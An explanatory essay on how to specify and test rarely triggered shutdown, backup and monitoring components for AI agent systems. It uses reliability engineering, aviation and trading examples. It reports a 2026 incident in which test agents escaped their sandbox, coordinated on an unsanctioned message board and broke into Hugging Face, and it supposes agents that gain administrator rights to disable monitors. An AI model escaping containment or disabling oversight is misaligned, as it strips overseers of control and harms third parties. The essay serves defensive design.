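# Shutdown, backup and tripwire components in AI systems that are never triggered

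## What a component that never fires is, and why its silence proves little

A dormant component is a part of a system that does nothing visible until there is an emergency, like a fire extinguisher or a standby generator. AI systems have three kinds: shutdown mechanisms, which stop the system; backups, which take over its work; and tripwires, which raise an alarm at signs of danger. A demand is an event in which a dormant component should act. Demands can be so rare that a component never faces one in its service life, and then nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

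The running example is an invented company that uses several hundred AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own) to answer customers, correct account records and send refunds. The tripwire is a software monitor that checks the agents' logs and pages an engineer when an action looks dangerous. The shutdown mechanism is the engineer's stop command, which should halt every agent at once. The backup is an older, less capable model that the company retired last year but kept installed, and it should take over urgent customer requests once the agents stop. All three have been in place for a year and the monitor has paged nobody, so the managers would like to conclude that the arrangement works.

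In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In September, California's governor ordered a panel of experts to consider such a switch (The Indian Express, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike began selling one. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of a competitor, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue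 AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". His objection also applies to other emergency stops, because stopping is only one of several steps.

### The trigger chain

The trigger chain is the series of steps from a demand to safety: detect the demand, decide what to do, act, and reach the safe state, meaning the condition the system should be in once the component has acted. Chemical plant engineers use a similar scheme. IEC (2003), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for safety systems in the process industry (new edition issued in 2016), describes such a system as consisting of sensors, a "logic solver" that turns their readings into a command, and final elements such as valves. Where a person's action forms part of the system, the standard requires designers to specify that person's availability and reliability and include both in the performance calculation.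 By that rule, the duty roster and the engineer with the pager are both part of the company's safety system.

Detection can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an administrator moves a third of the company's agents to new servers and nobody redirects their logs. The monitor keeps processing the logs it still receives, and its status light stays green. OpenAI had a roughly similar gap. The break-in came from a research workload, but OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, had concentrated on internal coding use rather than on research workloads.

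A second tool did cover that environment, and on June 27 it raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents were using a shared package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The process failed at the decision that followed, when the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented this, since the agents later used a different vulnerability and the company might have restarted the test in the meantime. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

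The next link is the action, which can fail even when the decision is right. The company's stop command may depend on a credential that expired in March, or it may reach only agents that the main scheduler started. After the incident, OpenAI began developing tools to find and halt evaluation workloads across the enterprise, which suggests that its responders had no single command for this in July.

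The last link is easy to forget because a successful stop seems to end the problem. *AI's kill switch*, in Gulf News, gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment. OpenAI's report describes two real cases. On July 5 the company took the compromised package server offline, then rebuilt it with several routes blocked. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the public internet again. Later that month, OpenAI's teams reported that every workload of the model family involved was shut down by July 23, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more low-traffic version.

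Stopping a system does not always make it safe. IEC notes that in some situations safety lasts only as long as someone or something keeps controlling the process. If the company's customers depend on its agents for urgent help, its safe state includes an older model that answers them. If that backup doesn't work, the chain is incomplete even when the agents stop perfectly.

None of these breaks shows on an ordinary day. A company whose chain has broken in four places has the same record of no pages, no stops and no takeovers as a company whose chain works. A hidden failure is a fault like these, which would stop the component from acting but gives no sign until the component is needed or tested. Such a fault may be easier to notice in the monitor, which runs all the time and may leave a trace if it crashes, than in the stop command or the older model, which do nothing between emergencies.

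Small chances of failure also compound along the chain. If each of the four links works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed, is then about 19%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a single cause can disable several components at once, or both create the emergency and disable its remedy. This is called a common-cause failure. If the company's monitor, stop command and older model all log in through the same account service, one outage there disables all three. An agent that obtains administrator rights is worse still, because it may be able to do damage and also switch off the monitor.

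### Acting too little and acting too much

A dormant component can fail to act on a demand, or it can act without one, which is called a spurious trip. Matthew Morton, writing for plant engineers, gives the example of a switch that should detect a dangerously low level in a tank. If it wrongly indicates a low level, the plant trips unnecessarily. If it sticks at a high level, the tank can run low while the switch still indicates a safe level. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the British regulator HSE, likewise separates "safe" failures, which may cause spurious trips, from "dangerous" ones, which may prevent the system from operating when required.

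It is doubtful that a spurious trip in an AI system is "safe". If the company's stop command fires by mistake, it may halt several hundred agents halfway through processing refunds and leave customers with a weaker model. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates the general point with an aircraft example. Engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider the new hazards that arise when that system fails.

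The company therefore needs each component to have two properties. Readiness means that the component would act correctly if a demand came now. Non-interference means that it leaves the system's normal behaviour unchanged while there is no demand. A spurious trip is the most obvious violation of non-interference, but a monitor that delays every refund by ten seconds also violates it, even if it never raises an alarm.

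Feedback on these two properties is lopsided. An engineer whom the monitor wakes at three in the morning over a harmless refund will complain the same day, and somebody will raise the alarm threshold, but nobody complains about a page that should have come and did not. A company that adjusts its monitor only in response to complaints will tend to make it page people less often, and the drop in pages will look like success.

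### What a silent year is worth

How much should a silent year change the managers' opinion of their monitor? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once they commit to some numbers. Say that at the start they put the chance that the monitor is dead at 10%, where "dead" means that it would page nobody whatever happened. A dead monitor stays silent for certain. A working monitor, if it catches every demand and never trips spuriously, stays silent only when no demand comes. If demands arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), so

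P(dead | a silent year) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−λ)).

With one demand expected every ten years (λ = 0.1), a working monitor has a 90% chance of staying silent for a year. The probability that the monitor is broken, given a silent year, is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.814), or about 11%, so the managers have learned almost nothing. With three demands expected a year, a working monitor has only a 5% chance of staying silent for the year, and the probability that a silent one is broken is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%.

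| Demands expected in the year | Chance that a working monitor stays silent | Chance that the monitor is dead, after a silent year | Chance that it missed at least one demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% | 66% |

The same rule in terms of odds shows that no choice of numbers supports the managers' conclusion. A silent year multiplies the odds that the monitor is dead by e^λ, which is never less than 1. Silence barely changes those odds when demands are rare and raises them when demands are common, so it is never strong evidence that the monitor is ready. A long record does not help either. Ten silent years at one demand per decade give the same 23% as one silent year at one demand a year, even before counting the chance that the monitor died during those ten years.

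The calculation assumes, among other things, that a working monitor catches every demand and that the managers know how often demands come. If a working monitor catches only half of all demands, the 69% chance that the monitor is dead falls to 33%, because a working one is then more likely to stay silent. If the managers think 0.1 and 3 demands a year equally likely, a silent year should leave them 86% confident that the lower rate is correct, but it also raises the chance that the monitor is dead from 10% to 19%.

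Missed demands can also come to light through damage or an outsider's complaint. If every missed demand surfaced this way, a year with no pages, damage or complaints would mean that no demand came, and the chance of a dead monitor would stay at exactly 10%. Even in this best case, silence is no evidence that the monitor works. The assumption is also optimistic, because discovery can be slow and can depend on the victim. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

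The rate of false alarms also affects what silence shows. If a working monitor would send about one false page a month, a year without any page makes it almost certain that the monitor is dead. A false page shows that the monitor was running and the pager was working that night, but not that the monitor would recognise a real attack.

A quiet year is some evidence against faults that are obvious when they happen, such as the monitor crashing with an error message or the stop command firing on its own. We learn nothing from it about hidden failures, which, as HSE points out, become more likely with time until something reveals them.

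To find out whether a component is ready, the company has to test it rather than wait. A proof test is a planned test that exercises the component to reveal hidden failures. For example, the company could issue the stop command one Sunday and count the agents still running. A seeded test suits the monitor better. Someone plants a harmless, known example of the danger in the logs, such as a fake refund to an account the company controls, and checks whether the page arrives. Replay means running a detector over the records of a past incident to see whether and when it would have raised an alarm. The company could obtain another firm's incident logs, run its monitor on them and compare the time of the first alarm with the time the damage began.

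## What must be specified for the time when nothing triggers the component

A test of a dormant component needs written criteria for passing. Suppose the company issues its stop command and 290 of its 300 agents halt within two minutes. Nobody can call that a pass or a failure unless somebody has already written down how many agents must halt and how quickly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists writing such a document, which names each safety measure and the requirements for testing it, among the basic steps of building a safety-critical system. An engineer could reasonably ask whether the document is worth writing for a component that may never run.

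### The case against requirements, and the case for them

Cost is the most obvious objection, and sometimes it is decisive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an autopilot function that takes over a fighter jet and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. Engineers demonstrated it on a standard F-16 in 1998, but Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, write that the hardware upgrades it needed were prohibitively expensive at the time. They estimated that the fleet of older F-16s with analog flight computers would have to fly for another 2.5 to 5.5 years before the system paid for itself, so on financial grounds alone, an aircraft due to retire sooner was not worth modifying.

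Requirements also lead to more code, which can fail. If the company requires its stop credential to be valid at all times, somebody will write an hourly job that checks it. That job holds a credential that can halt every agent, and a bug in the job might halt them all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, advise designers to keep critical components simple for this reason. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), write that every safety system that assists with an aircraft's functions has some chance of causing harm. Certifiers must weigh that chance against the deaths the system would prevent.

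These are good reasons to keep the specification short, but weaker reasons to omit it, because a component can affect the rest of the system even if nobody has specified it. Bloomfield and Rushby include "innocuity" among the things developers must verify, meaning that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements must have no unacceptable impact. Their example is a software library that a team installs for its trigonometric functions but that also contains other functions. A team that writes no requirements for its backup model still has to show that the model is harmless, with less information to work from.

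In their paper on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to check software against its specification. Investigators traced the accidents to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. One of their examples is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It stayed idle on most flights and pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. Its requirements did not deal properly with a fault in that single sensor. When the sensor failed, MCAS activated when it was not needed, and two aircraft crashed.

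If specifying what a component must do takes more work than the component is worth, it is sensible to remove the component. For example, a company that lacks the resources to specify what its older model must do should uninstall that model.

### Non-interference, readiness and reporting

A full specification covers non-interference, readiness and the reporting of any loss of readiness. For the company, it might look like this:

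| Component | Non-interference | Readiness | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Adds at most 50 milliseconds to any agent action; sends at most 12 false pages a year | Pages an engineer within 1 minute of any action on a written list of dangerous ones, for every running agent | Staff learn within 5 minutes if any agent's logs stop arriving |
| Stop command | Halts the agents by mistake at most once in 5 years | Halts every agent within 1 minute, and no agent sends a payment afterwards | Staff learn within 1 hour if its credential is invalid or an agent is out of its reach |
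| Older model | Receives no requests and can change no records until the agents stop | Answers urgent requests within 5 minutes of a stop, at the busiest hour's volume | Staff learn within 1 hour if it fails to load or its customer data is more than a day old |

The figures are invented, but the company can derive many of them from the loss it is willing to accept. If a hijacked agent can send 20 refunds a minute of up to $200 each, the company can lose up to $4,000 a minute. If managers will tolerate a loss of $50,000 per incident, the whole trigger chain must finish within 12.5 minutes. If the monitor takes one minute to page the engineer and the stop command takes one minute to work, the engineer has 10.5 minutes to wake up, read the logs and decide. With ten hijacked agents, losses can reach $50,000 in 75 seconds, which leaves no time for a human decision. The company would then have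 to lower the refund limit or let the monitor stop agents on its own.

A limit of twelve false pages a year can be hard to meet. If 300 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, the monitor examines about 110 million actions a year, so it can page someone by mistake only once in about nine million actions. Engineers who set this limit before building the monitor will know that they cannot page someone for every action that looks slightly odd.

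Some limits would also take too long to check by waiting. To be 95% confident that the stop command misfires no more than once in five years, the company would need about 15 years without a misfire. It has to check that limit another way, for example by listing every person and program that can issue the command and testing what happens when each one fails. The limit on false pages is easier to check, because the company can run the monitor on a year of stored logs and count the false pages.

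The reporting column matters because the conditions in the other two columns can hold one day and fail the next. A crashed component cannot report its own crash, so the company must assign this duty to something else and name the person who receives the report.

It is still unsettled how tight such limits should be for AI agents. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the requirements for safety monitoring of autonomous AI systems as a topic for further research. But it does state that any monitor must come with a recovery strategy for when it detects a problem. In the company's table, the older model is part of that strategy.

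### Soundness and transparency

Computer scientists have studied a formal version of the same problem, which is how to stop a program's bad behaviour without interfering with its good behaviour. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. The paper represents each rule as a security automaton, a simple machine with a set of states and a list of the steps each state permits.

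His first example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", where every step except sending is allowed. If the program then tries to send, the automaton has no transition for that step, so the monitor terminates the program. The company could use the same kind of automaton to enforce a rule that no agent may send a refund after changing the customer's bank details.

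Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended this work to monitors that can do more than terminate. An edit automaton can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions of its own. A monitor of this kind could drop one suspicious refund without halting the agent that tried to send it. The paper sets two conditions that any such monitor should meet. Write σ for the sequence of actions an agent attempts, M(σ) for the sequence that the monitor lets through, and P for the set of acceptable sequences. Then

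- soundness: M(σ) is in P, for every σ;
- transparency: if σ is in P, then M(σ) ≅ σ,

where ≅ means "has the same effect as". Soundness ensures that whatever gets past the monitor is acceptable, and transparency that the monitor does not change the meaning of a run that was acceptable already. Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter form of transparency, in which the monitor must pass each acceptable action before it looks at the next. That form suits an agent that sends a refund and waits for confirmation before it does anything else.

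A monitor can be sound and still be useless. If a monitor blocks everything, M(σ) is the empty sequence whatever the agent attempts. The empty sequence belongs to every P, because a program that has done nothing has broken no rule, so the monitor is sound for every possible policy. But it fails transparency on every acceptable run that contains an action with any effect, and the company's customers never get a refund. Schneider observes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. Real monitors are more likely to approach this extreme gradually. Adelard notes that narrow limits make an AI system much easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using it.

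The opposite extreme, a monitor that lets everything through (M(σ) = σ), is more relevant to a dormant component. It is always transparent, and in a year when no agent misbehaves, everything it lets through is acceptable, so it is also sound on the runs that took place. It fails soundness only because that condition must hold "for every σ", including runs that have not happened. A specification that described only normal operation would therefore accept a monitor that never blocks anything.

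The theory also depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real monitor. Schneider names three: the monitor can stop the program, its input matches what the program does, and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. When some agents' logs stop arriving, the monitor's rule is still correct, but the assumption about its input is false. The readiness column of the table turns assumptions like these into requirements with limits. The company's monitor also has a more basic limitation: it reads logs, so it detects a refund only after the agent has sent it. Ligatti and colleagues list the inability to suppress or change an action among the situations where enforcement can fail. The company therefore cannot promise that there will be no loss and has to specify a maximum.

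A monitor that works by stopping things cannot enforce some requirements. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the program, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation. The requirement that urgent customers get an answer within five minutes is of the same kind, and only a working backup can meet it.

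### Auto GCAS: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that US Air Force pilots flew controllable F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Typically the pilot was disoriented, distracted or unconscious from acceleration. Warning systems helped less than engineers had hoped. Warnings must come early enough for the pilot to react, so they often come when there is no real danger, and Griffin and colleagues write that pilots learned to ignore them. An automatic system can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

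Even when the pilot never notices it, Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It then uses the aircraft's position to look up the terrain ahead in a digital map, divides that terrain into strips and keeps the highest point of each. If the calculated path touches the resulting profile, the system takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

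Griffin and colleagues report that the designers of a ground collision avoidance system based the whole design on three requirements, in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system therefore goes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might endanger the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction for people building open-source versions, gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a "recovery" based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

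Ligatti and colleagues treat soundness as the minimum and call a monitor that achieves only soundness "conservative". The Auto GCAS designers instead put something close to transparency first and the system's purpose last, because operators switch off a safety system that keeps interfering. LeClair and colleagues partly blame nuisance-prone warning systems that pilots ignore or disable for the continuing ground collisions of small civilian aircraft.

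This reason applies equally to an engineer who gets too many pages. The full ranking is harder to transfer to AI agents. An F-16 usually has an alert pilot who is also trying to avoid the ground, so an inactive Auto GCAS leaves the aircraft as safe as it was without the system. The company's agents may have no such second safeguard. If an agent could cause a far larger loss than a few hours' interruption would, the company should accept more spurious stops than a fighter pilot would. It should still write down how many it will accept, so that nobody sets the limit by muting the pager.

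*Nuisance* has a narrow meaning in this field. LeClair and colleagues use it for an activation that is unnecessary but harmless, such as one that comes a little early. If the pilot has to intervene to prevent something worse, the paper classifies the activation as an unsafe condition and assesses it under "do no harm". The company needs the same distinction, because a single limit on "false alarms" would cover both a false page and a false stop, which is far more harmful.

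The designers also found that a harder pull-up reduces nuisance activations without weakening protection. It needs less room, so the system can let the pilot fly closer to the ground before it intervenes. A fast stop command would help the company in the same way. If it halts all agents in five seconds instead of one minute, the monitor can gather evidence for 55 more seconds before it has to raise the alarm.

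The results look good, although most of the figures come from the system's developers. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Each save is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious. The FAA VAIL Project claims more strongly that no F-16 has had such an accident in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. It cites no accident records for this, so the laboratory's count is more reliable.

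The record on nuisance activations is less precise. Griffin and colleagues say that in flight tests Auto GCAS did not adversely affect what the aircraft could do. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested the system on F-16s and F-35s, write that military versions must have low nuisance rates but that some nuisance is expected. They describe the nuisance level of their own experimental version for small civilian aircraft as low, but it flew only 53 sorties, totaling 61.3 hours. Even if no nuisance activations occurred in that time, the tests would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 20 flight hours.

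The three ranked requirements have a gap that the company should not copy, because a system that has inhibited itself for a whole year still meets the top two by doing no harm and never interfering. Auto GCAS has integrity monitors that check the health of its parts and determine whether a recovery would be safe. A specification must also state who learns that protection is off, and how soon.

### Dead code, deactivated code and Knight Capital

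Aviation also has rules for software that is on an aircraft but is not supposed to run. DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software normally follow, distinguishes two cases. The first is dead code, which is there because of a development error, traces to no requirement, and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft's computer. Developers should remove it, then analyse what the removal affects and whether they need to verify anything again.

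Deactivated code traces to a requirement, but the developers do not intend it to run in the current configuration. It may be a leftover function from an earlier product, or an option that only some customers' aircraft use. The standard allows it to stay if a mechanism keeps it from affecting the active functions. For a leftover function, the developers must show by analysis and testing that it cannot run inadvertently. For an option, they must also test it in the configurations that use it.

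The company's stop command is ordinary active code by DO-178C's definitions and belongs to neither category, because it has a purpose and can run today if someone issues it. Developers still have to test it, even though it is rarely triggered. Between its retirement and the day someone named it as the backup, the older model was a leftover that nobody intended to run, so the company should have been able to show that nothing could run it.

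The trading firm Knight Capital had a leftover of this kind and no such protection. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight's order router contained a function called Power Peg, which split large customer orders into smaller ones. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place and callable. Power Peg relied on a separate counter to stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and did not retest the function.

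In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked. When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

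That morning, before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that reported the fault with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading went wrong, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That made matters worse, because flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

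Like the company's older model, Power Peg went out of use but stayed installed and reachable while people changed the systems around it. It was not a safety component, and because it could still run, it was not dead code by DO-178C's definitions either. If a forgotten routing rule sends a customer to the older model on an ordinary day, the model may issue refunds under last year's limits. The table's requirement that the model can change no records until the agents stop is meant to prevent this, and the company can test it by sending the model a refund request while the agents are running.

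## How hidden failures build up, and how often to test

A stop command that passes its test on Monday can break on Tuesday, and the fault can go unnoticed until the next test or emergency. The longer the time between tests, the more likely the command is to fail when someone needs it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, express this risk as an average probability of failure on demand.

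### The basic formula

Suppose hidden failures strike a component at random, at a constant rate of λ a year, and somebody tests it every T years. Suppose also that the test finds every fault and that a repair follows at once. The chance that the component is dead t years after its last test is then

P(dead at time t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

as long as λt is small. This chance is zero just after a test, climbs in nearly a straight line to λT, and drops back to zero at the next test. The definition in IEC 61508, which the German safety-research group RVS reprints, describes it as a saw-tooth curve. An emergency can come at any point on that curve, so the useful figure is its average height:

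PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Suppose the company's stop command develops hidden failures at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average, and the company tests it once a year. The average probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so the command would fail in about one emergency in a hundred. If a yearly test finds the command broken, it has been broken for about six months on average.

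IEC 61508 divides these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists them for components that rarely face a demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the component reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
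| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

At 0.01, the stop command is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the company expects one emergency every ten years, it should expect the stop command to fail in an emergency about once every 1,000 years.

The formula works only if tests are much more frequent than demands. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. If the agents need stopping three times a year and the company tests once a year, the company will usually discover a fault during an emergency rather than a test.

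λ is also hard to estimate. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a component with a failure rate close to that of the stop command would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before it failed one. A plant with 25 such components would have a failed test roughly every two years, and its operators could estimate the rate from their own records. The company has only one stop command. Even if it passed every yearly test, the company would learn very little about whether λ is 0.02 or 0.002, so the figure of 0.02 is an assumption.

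The company is also unprotected while a known fault is being repaired, if the agents keep running. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a plant with a pair of components that take a month to repair. If the operators disconnect both whenever either needs repair, and keep the plant running, the repairs contribute over 50 times as much to the probability of failure as hidden faults do. So when a test finds the stop command broken, the company should pause the agents, or at least those that can send money, until the command works again.

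### Faults that the test misses

Few tests find every fault. The company's test might send the stop command to a handful of test agents. That would reveal an expired credential, but not that the command cannot reach agents on a new group of servers. Engineers call the fraction of hidden failures that a test can find its proof test coverage. Write C for the coverage and L for the number of years until the company replaces the whole mechanism, which removes the remaining faults. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives the formula

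PFDavg = C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2.

If the test finds 60% of faults and the rest persist for 10 years, the result is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.046, more than four times the figure for a perfect test. Faults that the test cannot find account for 87% of it. Even if the company ran the same test every hour, the result would not fall below 0.04.

HSE makes the same point with a valve that engineers can fully test only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.032. A partial test every three months lowers this to 0.015, but no amount of partial testing can lower it below 0.014.

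The 61508 Association works through a larger example, with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two shutoff valves. The system reduces risk by a factor of 717 with perfect yearly tests, but by only 295 if the tests find 90% of faults in the sensors, 98% in the electronics and 85% in the valves. About 80% of the remaining probability of failure comes from the valves. The valve test includes closing and inspecting them but not checking for internal leaks, which make up 15% of valve failures in the reference data. A test of the stop command has a similar gap if it counts halted agents but does not check whether any payment still went out.

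Car makers calculate a related figure under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard calls a fault latent if it is harmless on its own and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it in time, so that it can still combine with a second fault and cause harm. An example is a fault that disables the circuit meant to catch errors in the power steering. The steering works normally until it makes an error that the dead circuit should have caught. The latent-fault metric is

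LFM = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults that are not dangerous on their own).

The standard's targets are 60%, 80% and 90% for its three most demanding risk classes. The standard applies the metric only to random hardware faults, but the same idea can be applied to the company's stop command. If 40% of the command's faults go unnoticed, it scores 60%, which meets only the lowest of the three targets.

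The metric is a ratio, so it is easy to improve without improving safety. Suppose the company adds a status display that fails as often as the stop command, and staff notice all of the display's failures. The total fault rate doubles, the rate of latent faults stays the same, and the score rises from 60% to 80%, although the stop command is no more likely to work. ISO 26262 therefore also limits the absolute rate at which hardware faults lead to danger.

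### Two components with a shared weakness

The company could install a second mechanism, such as a switch that cuts the agents' network access. If each mechanism fails on 1% of demands and they fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.0001 probability that both fail. The correct figure is a little higher if staff test both on the same day, because the chance that each is broken then peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand derive (λT)²/3 for this case, which comes to 0.00013.

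Common-cause failures make a much bigger difference. Ariane 5 is a well-known case: on the rocket's first flight in 1996, the backup guidance unit ran the same software as the active one and failed on the same error. The usual way to include such failures is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that disable its partner as well. The probability that both mechanisms fail is then

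PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If 10% of failures are common-cause, this gives 0.00011 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. The second mechanism makes a failure about nine times less likely, but someone who assumed independence would have expected 75 to 100 times. Shared causes account for 90% of the remaining risk, so making either mechanism more reliable against its own faults would reduce that risk only slightly.

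β is often a guess. According to The 61508 Association, engineers typically take the most conservative value without evaluating their own system. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that few people outside the nuclear industry have systematically studied how often such failures happen. It found higher values of β than many data sources list. A β of 10% may be far too low for a stop command and a network switch that both depend on the same login service.

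Staggering the tests reduces risk without adding more tests. The company can test the stop command in January and the network switch in July, instead of both in January. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, calculates that even spacing reduces the average risk from independent failures by three-eighths. A shared fault that disables both mechanisms also lasts three months on average instead of six, because the next test of either one reveals it. As long as staff check both mechanisms whenever either fails, the total risk falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0006.

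### When testing does harm

By the basic formula, more frequent testing is always better. But a test can put the component out of service. To test the stop command, for example, engineers may redirect it to test agents, so that it cannot reach the real ones until they have restored the settings. If each test disables the component for τ years, the component is out of service for a fraction τ/T of the time, and the total probability of failure is

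λT/2 + τ/T.

The first term grows with the interval T and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ/2 = τ/T², so the best interval is T = √(2τ/λ). If a test takes the stop command out of service for 0.001 years (about nine hours), the best interval is √(0.002/0.02) ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months.

| Test interval | From hidden failures | From testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
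| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 0.32 years | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 |
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.021 |

Weekly testing is almost five times worse than yearly testing here. Doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so the company does not need precise values of λ and τ. Golay's version of the formula also includes repair time. In his example, a component has one failure per 10,000 hours and takes 25 hours to test, and the best interval is 716 hours, or about a month.

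Tests can also cause lasting damage. Golay lists wear, new defects, work on the wrong component, and failure to return the component to service correctly, and writes that human errors are typically the most important factor. If one test in a hundred leaves the stop command pointing at the test agents, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds about 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand. The test interval does not affect this amount, because each test that removes the error can also reintroduce it.

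McWilliams and Martz (1981), in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, modelled four kinds of human error in testing and repairing standby systems at nuclear plants. Only one of them, leaving a working system disabled after a test, significantly reduced the best availability that operators could achieve. It also had the largest effect on the best test interval when there was no alarm to announce failures. The company can guard against this error by ending each test with a check by a second person that the stop command can reach the real agents again.

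The Chernobyl disaster shows how much harm a test can do. On 26 April 1986, staff at the plant's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power cooling pumps after the plant lost its outside power supply. To prepare, they blocked the emergency core cooling system and a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped. The approved procedure included both steps, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The IAEA's advisory group did not think that the blocked cooling system contributed to the accident, but it criticised the plant for running at half power for about 11 hours without the system, which was not part of the planned test.

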